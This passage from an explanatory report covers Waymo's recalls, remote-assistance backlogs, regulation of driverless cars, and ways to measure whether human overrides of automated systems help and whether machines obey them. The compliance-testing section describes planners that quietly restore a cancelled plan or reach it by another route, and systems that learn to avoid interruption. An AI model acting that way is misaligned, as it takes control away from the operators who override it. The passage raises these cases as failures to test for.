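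The fix may still have had an effect. The fault was active for about two months before the fix, but the period since then is about a year, and the fleet has grown. Some cars may also have passed buses for a different reason, such as failing to recognise the stop arm. To find out, investigators would have to sort the violations by cause and compare them with the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period.

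Construction zones exposed a similar conflict between rules. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix in April 2026, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into pre-planned zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. These seven cars had failed to recognise the zone, had put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of it, or both. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police chased one Waymo car through a construction zone that month with a couple on board.

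### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

The remedy for those 13 entries improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones a higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June 2026, but Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but three days later another three cars drove into coned-off lanes.

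The other recall of 19 November covers these 11 entries. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

A day after three Waymo cars entered a construction zone, another tried to get past a police traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, a highway patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Police do this to make a gap in traffic while someone clears debris or a crash. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder to overtake before the patrol car blocked it. It may have treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle with room beside it. A human driver who had never seen a traffic break could also be confused, as Hogan was, but would probably guess that the police don't want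 anyone to overtake a patrol car with its lights on.

Better maps could prevent only some of these failures. Highway agencies can send planned closures to the company in advance, so that the car avoids them without having to read a sign. Waymo made changes of this kind after the Phoenix entries. A traffic break isn't scheduled, so the car has to recognise it on the spot.

In mid-November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. On 18 November Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Avoiding freeways can lengthen riders' journeys, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, which covered an earlier suspension. It adds that riders had complained about slow trips before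 Waymo had approval to use freeways.

Press reports disagree about how many cars the November recalls cover. 界面 and Rivers both give 4,488 in their accounts of the federal notices. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871, which is the number in the federal filing on the earlier construction-zone recall. That recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recalls also include the sixth generation.

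| Recall | Fault | Cars | Events reported | Fix complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drives on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | 12 citations | 17 November 2025 |
| June 2026 | Enters freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Enters closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries | Not yet |
| November 2026 | Doesn't stay stopped for an officer | 4,488 | A collision | 6 November 2026 |

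### When every car asks for help at once

When a self-driving car can't interpret a scene, a person can help remotely, as long as they respond quickly. Waymo's remote assistants look at the car's camera images and answer a question or suggest a path, while the car still controls the steering and brakes. An assistant might confirm that the woman in the road is a police officer, or that the cones close the left lane.

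On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some sent a request to an assistant to confirm this before crossing. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of requests had created a backlog. Cars stood in the road waiting for answers, which added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

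This can happen suddenly. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds to answer. Twelve assistants can answer 24 requests a minute and the cars send about 17, so waits are short. Then a power cut makes each car request help after every 5 minutes of driving. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the fleet settles at the point where the moving cars send the 24 requests a minute that the assistants can handle. Only 120 cars are then moving, and the other 880 stand still, each waiting about 37 minutes for an answer. Preventing the queue would take more than 90 assistants.

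The average number of requests is a poor guide to staffing because a disaster can leave many cars needing help at once, just as a heatwave can lead many people to opt out of power savings at once. A disaster also brings out the officers and firefighters whose signals the cars most need help interpreting.

The company can reduce the load on its assistants by using one answer for many cars. Once an assistant has confirmed that the lights in a district are out, the coordinator can tell the whole fleet. After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages to help them cross dark junctions more decisively. A car that still gets no answer should pull over if it can, because stopping in its lane may block a fire engine. The June recall also gave assistants more ways to help a car that has entered a construction zone. This works for isolated mistakes, but it gives the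 fleet another reason to call for help during a widespread emergency.

### What regulators require

The federal government warned in July 2026 about automated cars that block emergency crews. A car can do this without disobeying anyone, since stopping is its usual fallback and it may not have been told to move. State rules therefore require cars to obey signals and also give crews a way to reach the company and get a stopped car moved.

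A law that Texas passed in 2025 requires companies to get the state's authorisation to run driverless cars commercially. They must give emergency services a plan that explains how to contact the company's support staff, tell whether the automated system is engaged, and remove the car from the road. The state can suspend a company whose cars endanger the public.

California has more detailed requirements, which took effect in July 2026. Each driverless car needs a two-way voice link so that an officer beside it can speak to a person at the company. Under DMV rules, the company must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic message marking an area on the map, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

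Such a message lets the car skip the hardest steps in recognising an order, which are finding a person, judging a uniform and reading a gesture, because the command comes through a channel whose users the company can check in advance. It suits a large fire that will close several streets for hours, but it can't replace recognition on the street. A fire engine travelling at 30 miles an hour covers a mile in two minutes, so a car just ahead of it still has to respond to the siren.

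California police can now also issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before this, officers who stopped such a car had no driver to ticket. The notices create a record of violations that did not end in a crash.

### What a low crash rate leaves out

Waymo defends its cars mainly by pointing to their crash record. Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A reduction anywhere near that size would greatly benefit public safety, and the recalls don't contradict it. But the figure measures serious crashes per mile, and most of those miles involve no police officer, road worker or stopped school bus.

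Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles in a year and has 80 injury crashes, compared with 400 for human drivers over the same distance. It receives one command every 10,000 miles, or 10,000 in all, and ignores 5% of them. If one in 200 ignored commands leads to an injury, disobedience accounts for 2.5 of the 80 crashes. The fleet's crash rate then depends very little on how well it obeys:

| Commands ignored | Injury crashes | Compared with human drivers |
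|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 80% fewer |
| 10% | 82.5 | 79% fewer |
| All | 127.5 | 68% fewer |

Even a fleet that never obeyed anyone's orders would look much safer than human drivers by its crash rate. That rate also includes many crashes that have nothing to do with orders. For example, federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and no report suggests that the car had ignored a command.

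None of the 11 entries into closed lanes led to a collision, but that is only somewhat reassuring. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of a collision, there would still have been a 31% chance of none. Hogan thinks the car at the traffic break probably wouldn't have caused much harm, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding things. According to the school-bus filing, the cars' sensors likewise kept working as they drove past. But a closure protects workers by letting them stop watching for traffic. If a worker steps out from behind a truck 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 65 miles an hour, the car reaches that spot in about a second and can't stop in time, even with perfect sensors.

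Disobedience can also do harm without a crash. A stationary robotaxi can make a fire engine three minutes late to a fire, and crash statistics don't include the harm caused by that delay. Officers who don't trust the cars may have to watch them instead of the rest of the scene.

Software can be corrected faster than human drivers can. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, and correcting the habits of that many people would take years. However, a faulty update can also spread to the whole fleet within weeks, as the one that caused the school-bus violations did.

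### Impostors and mistaken orders

A car that obeys people on the street will sometimes obey someone who has no authority to direct traffic. Hogan asks what happens if someone who isn't a police officer waves a robotaxi through a red light. The car can't check the identity of everyone who signals to it, but it can require more certainty for some orders than for others.

These levels can be far apart. In the example of the hidden officer, entering a junction wrongly costs $1,000 on average, and holding up 20 cars for 30 seconds costs $3.33. With those figures, the car should obey a stranger's signal to stop even if there is only about a 1 in 300 chance that the person has the authority to direct traffic. If the stranger waves it through a red light, the car should be about 99.7% sure of that authority before it obeys. A person in ordinary clothes who holds up both hands after a crash can therefore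 stop the car, but someone sending it into cross traffic needs a uniform, a patrol car or other strong evidence of authority.

This rule lets pranksters stop cars, much as bold drivers can exploit a car that always gives way. The car should stop and then ask an assistant, who can check with the police if necessary and let the car continue. Pranksters would then delay the passengers by a minute or two.

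Real officers make mistakes too. An officer may wave a car forward without seeing a cyclist coming up on the far side of a van. The order gives the car priority over other traffic but doesn't guarantee that the way is clear. The safety envelope still applies, so the car waits for the cyclist. When two officers give opposite signals, the car should obey the signal to stop, because it can correct an unnecessary stop a moment later.

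An order can also conflict with another authority's rule. Hogan imagines a police officer sending a robotaxi on a detour that leads onto a highway it isn't allowed to use. At the entrance, the car would have to disobey either the officer or the regulator. If it stopped there, it would block everyone the officer had sent the same way. It should recognise the conflict before it sets off, stay where it is and connect the officer to an assistant, who can explain the ban and agree on another route.

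## Measuring whether overrides work

Measuring whether overrides work requires checking separately whether people override when they should and whether the system does what they order. A robotaxi that stops for a police officer has honoured an override, even if stopping was a bad idea. A grid engineer may make a good decision that the coordinator fails to carry out.

### Catches and false overrides

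Suppose a coordinator makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are wrong. The operator can let each one stand or override it. Overriding a wrong decision is a catch, and overriding a correct one is a false override. Three measures follow:

- Catch rate: catches divided by wrong decisions
- False-override rate: false overrides divided by correct decisions
- Net benefit: catches × the cost of a missed error, minus false overrides × the cost of a false override

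If a missed error costs 20 and a false override costs 2, the 50 errors cost 1,000 when nobody intervenes. Two operators who each override 60 decisions can have very different effects:

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 30 | 5 |
| False overrides | 30 | 55 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 10% |
| False-override rate | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Cost of missed errors | 400 | 900 |
| Cost of false overrides | 60 | 110 |
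| Total cost | 460 | 1,010 |

Both operators override 6% of decisions, so a manager who tracks only that figure would see no difference between them. The second operator does better than chance, since 60 random overrides would catch only 3 errors on average, but those overrides still do slightly more harm than good.

An override is worth making when the chance that the decision is wrong exceeds 2/(20 + 2), or about 9%. That is why the first operator can be mistaken in half of all overrides and still reduce the total loss by more than half. If a false override also caused a loss of 20, the threshold would be 50% and the same 60 overrides would gain nothing. The calculation also assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss, which isn't true when an operator cancels a bad reroute and chooses another bad one.

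Catch rates are hard to measure when errors are rare. Even if an operator catches 30 of 50 errors, their long-run catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. A control room that sees five wrong recommendations a year would learn more by planting known errors in training simulations.

### Packers, merchants and price managers

The best field evidence comes from warehouses and shops, where mistakes lead to financial losses, not deaths. Packers at Alibaba's warehouses get instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and in what order to fill it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. They distinguish information deviations, in which the packer has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution, from complexity deviations, in which the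 packer can't or won't follow the instructions exactly. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, gives an order with many items or awkward shapes as an example of the second kind.

When packers changed the planned box, they chose a larger one about three quarters of the time, and packing took about 50% longer, according to slides from Dinalog, a Dutch logistics institute. The difficulty of the orders may explain some of the extra time, because packers depart from the plan most often on difficult orders.

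Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which orders would make packers switch to a larger box, and prescribed the larger box for those orders from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the orders the model flagged, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller reports an estimated saving of more than $2.6 million a year, although larger boxes cost more. The trial supports planning for people's overrides, but it can't be used to estimate the value of each override because nobody blocked any.

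An American car-parts retailer used an algorithm to flag slow-selling products for removal from its shelves, and its merchants rejected more than half of these choices. To measure the effect of these overrides, the company followed them in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, for 12 months and more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, as Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. For products new to the market, however, they raised it by more than 23%. A new product has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, while merchants can ask the manufacturers how it is selling.

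A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the demand forecast used by the inventory algorithm, and profitability rose by 4.92%. Differences in products and period may explain part of this, but the two results suggest that people may do more good by correcting an algorithm's information than by replacing its decision. For example, a traffic manager could tell the coordinator that a lane is closed and let it recalculate the routes.

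Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix contains a real case of similar override rates with different results. Among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of those with high margins and 79% of those with low margins. The changes raised profits on the first group and had no detectable effect on the second. The appendix also shows why a person with useful knowledge can make a forecast worse. If ε is the algorithm's error and η is the merchant's change, the variance of the new error is:

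var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The change reduces the variance only if it tends to offset the error strongly enough to outweigh the variation it adds. Here the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770.

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Managers can override it with a deeper discount, which they always apply to every country at once. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials of these overrides. The first took the half that looked least profitable in the company's own forecasts and blocked a random selection of them for 15 days, without the managers' knowledge. Prices rose by 30%, revenue fell by 60% and profit rose by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because the baseline combined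 profitable products with loss-making ones.

The second trial covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their expected quality. Revenue on the affected products fell by 38%, but profit did not change significantly. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, so managers were adding something the algorithm lacked.

In these results, Zalando's forecasts helped separate good overrides from bad ones, which challenges the view that a machine can't assess the people who overrule it. But the company could check the forecasts by blocking overrides at random, and a wrongly blocked discount does limited damage. A control room can't safely block an engineer's vetoes at random to check its coordinator's assessments of them.

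Whether an override counts as bad also depends on what the company measures. Store managers may depart from automated orders because their incentives differ from the system's goal of minimising cost (van Donselaar et al., 2010, *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*). A company that measures only the cost of stock will judge a manager wrong for bringing a delivery forward to spread out the staff's work.

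Software does not reliably outperform human discretion either. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases chosen by either a manager or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists lowered the on-time completion rate by 5 percentage points. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which pools about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products.

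### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, lowers the share of system errors that people catch. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Neither kind appears in a log of overrides, so testers have to look for both deliberately.

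Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied errors of commission. In their experiment, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 members of the public of similar age and education had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person answered, received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could then change the answer. Of all trials that used the easier images and AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9% and the cadets in 3.9%. Among only those with wrong advice, the estimates are 18.2% and 8.3% after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets' training may explain their advantage, but they also took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar.

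The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates unwarranted distrust. The figure is based on roughly as many trials as there were for all the easier images with AI advice, and about half of that advice was correct, so it seems to include people who kept an answer that already agreed with the AI. A fair measure would count only trials in which the advice was right and the person's first answer was wrong.

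Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures and put in known errors. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure. A single overall catch rate would hide that difference. A coordinator's plan that looks normal but breaks an unusual safety condition is more like the third kind of error.

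People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Paying a bonus to the most accurate participants made no clear difference. When people had to supply the right figure each time they rejected one, they rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, and the statistical model showed no change in accuracy. Control rooms that collect engineers' reasons for vetoes should therefore let each veto take effect first and ask for the reason afterwards.

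Experts make these errors too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged from tissue images whether more than 25% of the cells were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, correctly in 29 and wrongly in 38. Time pressure didn't make wrong changes more frequent, but when experts made them, their estimates were less accurate under time pressure.

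Automation bias is often weaker when people do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of it was much weaker or absent in studies that gave experts realistic tasks, compared with studies of online workers with no stake in the answer. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that air traffic controllers learn from colleagues which unusual cases their tools handle badly, and compare one tool with another when in doubt.

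*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people who had come to rely on a system that gave direct answers became worse at noticing even its obvious errors. Operators should therefore repeat the test over time, because people may catch fewer errors in the third year than they did in the first month.

### Testing whether the system obeys

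To test the machine, it doesn't matter whether the command is wise. A tester can tell a warehouse robot to stop for no reason and measure what it does:

| Test | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Time to yield | Seconds from the end of the command to the first action that complies |
| Share honoured | Commands the system carries out, divided by commands people give |
| Persistence | Share of commands the system follows for as long as they apply |
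| Return to the cancelled plan | Share of overrides after which the system resumes the old plan without permission |
| Disturbance | Extra delay and hard braking for everyone else |

Average response times can hide slow responses. If a robot obeys 99 commands in half a second each and one in 30 seconds, the average is about 0.8 seconds. Testers should report the slowest responses, and count a command the robot never obeyed as slower than any other instead of leaving it out.

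Whether a machine keeps obeying a command needs a separate test, because it can obey promptly and then stop obeying. Some Waymo cars, for example, stopped for a school bus and then drove on too early. Testers can check for this by blocking the machine's view, cutting its radio link or restarting its software while the command still applies.

A planner that recalculates every few seconds can bring back a cancelled plan. Unless the designers turn the override into a constraint, the old plan still scores best, so the planner chooses it again. It may also reach the same result another way, such as by sending robots into a closed aisle from the other end. The planner can propose the old plan again if new information supports it, but it needs permission to carry it out. Override tests need repeating after each round of training, because a system that keeps learning can also learn to avoid interruption.

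Suppose stopping one robot delays 40 others by 12 seconds each, or 8 minutes in all. If even the best possible rerouting would have caused 3 minutes of delay, those 3 minutes are an unavoidable result of the command, and the other 5 are attributable to the coordinator. Testers should read this result alongside the time to yield, since a car can yield quickly by braking so hard that the driver behind nearly hits it.

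Simulation can measure all five. The tester runs a scenario twice with the same random numbers, once with the command and once without, and the difference between the runs is the disturbance. Over thousands of runs, the tester can issue the command at awkward moments, such as halfway through a merge. But if the simulator passes the command to the planner as data, the test doesn't show whether the system can notice and understand it.

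Testers can measure whether a car obeys human commands on a closed course. An actor in uniform gives the signal, and synchronised clocks on the actor and the car time the response. A parked van can hide the actor afterwards. Other test vehicles record how hard they have to brake. If a car obeys 300 varied commands without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it would ignore fewer than 1% of commands like these. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 commands without a failure.

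In service, the system's own log is a poor record of the commands people give, because it omits those the system fails to detect. If people give 1,000 commands and the system detects 900 and obeys 891, the log shows 99% compliance, but the true figure is 89%. An accurate count needs an independent source, such as control-room audio, roadside cameras or officers' reports. The recordings also show how long the system took to yield and whether it kept obeying or went back to its old plan. The disturbance a command causes is harder to measure because nobody can rerun the same minute without the command, so analysts have to compare that minute with similar places and times when no command was given.

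Testers should list separately the cases in which a safety envelope stopped the system from obeying an override, such as when a car waits for a cyclist although an officer has waved it on. Someone outside the company should check that list, because the company could otherwise record ordinary failures as safety cases.

### Building erratic test people

All these tests need people who behave unpredictably, and the simplest source is a recording. Fisac and colleagues replayed recordings of people walking to a simulated drone. The movements are real, but the recorded people can't react, so a replay can show collisions that people would have avoided and miss others they would have caused.

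A model of an ordinary person can react, and testers can make it erratic by lengthening its reaction time or making it miss signs or press the wrong pedal. Testers can also script mistakes in speech. *AIRHILT* (2025) describes an aviation simulator in which a pilot cleared to land on runway 01 reads back "runway 19", the tower answers "roger", and the tower later clears another aircraft to take off from 01. In other scripts, an aircraft never hears that the tower has cancelled its take-off, or a crew accepts a clearance meant for someone else. The test is whether an assistant warns of the conflict, and how soon. This method covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to include.

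Training a population of artificial partners can produce behaviour that nobody scripted. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) give each partner a hidden reward based on events in a shared task, such as picking up an ingredient in the video game Overcooked. The weights on these events vary between partners, so one may favour a certain ingredient even when it slows the team down. The researchers train each partner alongside a teammate that learns the best response to it, then select a varied set of partners for testing. The system under test has to work out each partner's preferences from how it plays.

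These partners have unusual goals, but training makes them competent at achieving them. They don't become tired, confused or drunk, and their goals can only involve events on the list. Giving them human delays and slips, as Simmons and colleagues did with their simulated pilots, would cover more of what real people do.

Live participants can react, misunderstand and invent tactics, as the players at the one-lane bridge did. But they know they are in a test, they are expensive, and testers can't ask them to drive drunk or run in front of a truck. A few dozen volunteers may also never show the rare behaviour that matters. Simulations can include that behaviour far more often than it really occurs, as long as testers then adjust the results for its real frequency. If a planner fails in 2% of encounters with a driver who reverses on a slip road, and one encounter in 10,000 involves such a driver,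 the expected rate of these failures is two per million encounters.

### What would have happened otherwise

The example with 1,000 decisions gave the number of wrong ones, but in practice nobody sees what a plan would have caused once an engineer has cancelled it. Comparing overridden decisions with the rest doesn't help much, because people override the difficult cases, so the overrides could look harmful even if each one prevented something worse.

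One remedy is replay, which puts the cancelled decision back into a record of what happened. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* does this for staff who order less fresh food than the software proposes. They do so more often after a product has sold out, apparently because they mistake the low sales from an empty shelf for low demand. In records from two stores, staff had cut 842 of 3,901 proposed orders, and the product ran out after 154 of those cuts. The researchers then worked out what three rules for blocking cuts would have done:

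| Cuts the rule blocks | Cuts blocked | Followed by an empty shelf | Change in profit | Change in cost of holding stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Made within a week of selling out | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |

Profit per item was about four times the cost of holding it, so the first rule would have lost money and the last would have gained about four times what it cost. Replay is fairly convincing here because a larger order would hardly have changed how many customers came in. On a road, drivers would have reacted to the cancelled plan, so the record becomes unreliable within seconds. A simulation can continue from that point, but the result then depends on how it models people.

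Random assignment avoids that dependence. The car-parts retailer and Zalando randomly ignored some overrides, which would be indefensible in a control room where the engineer may be protecting a repair crew. A coordinator can instead randomise prompts, such as a reminder to check for crews, and leave every decision with the engineer. In the Peruvian experiment, randomly assigned suggestions of completion dates increased timely completion by about 4 percentage points.

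Suppose engineers see a prompt for 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and none for another 1,000. They override 100 decisions with the prompt and 60 without it, and the total costs are 700 and 800. The value of an override is then:

(800 − 700) / (100 − 60) = 2.5

This holds only if the prompt affects costs through overrides alone. A prompt that also distracted engineers from another screen would bias the estimate. The estimate covers only the 40 extra overrides, not the 60 that engineers would have made anyway, which may be more valuable.

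In shadow operation, the coordinator calculates its decisions without carrying them out. Nashville's older speed-limit rule ran this way while the AI controlled the signs, so researchers could compare the two systems' warnings under the same traffic. The method works well for forecasts and warnings. When decisions change the traffic, it records the coordinator's first choice but not its consequences, because a minute after an engineer's override, the coordinator is already responding to a situation the engineer created.

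| Method | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Likely result of the cancelled decision | People in the record can't react to it |
| Randomised prompts | Average effect of the extra overrides | Needs many decisions and can't judge a single one |
| Shadow operation | What the machine would have chosen | Doesn't show what that choice would have caused |

A control room can combine them by saving the shadow plan at each override and simulating what follows with several models of human behavior. It can check the simulator on decisions that engineers let stand, whose real outcomes are recorded. If the simulator predicts those outcomes poorly, its results are weak evidence that an engineer was mistaken. Even if it predicts them well, it may be less accurate on the overridden cases, because engineers tend to intervene when something unusual is happening.
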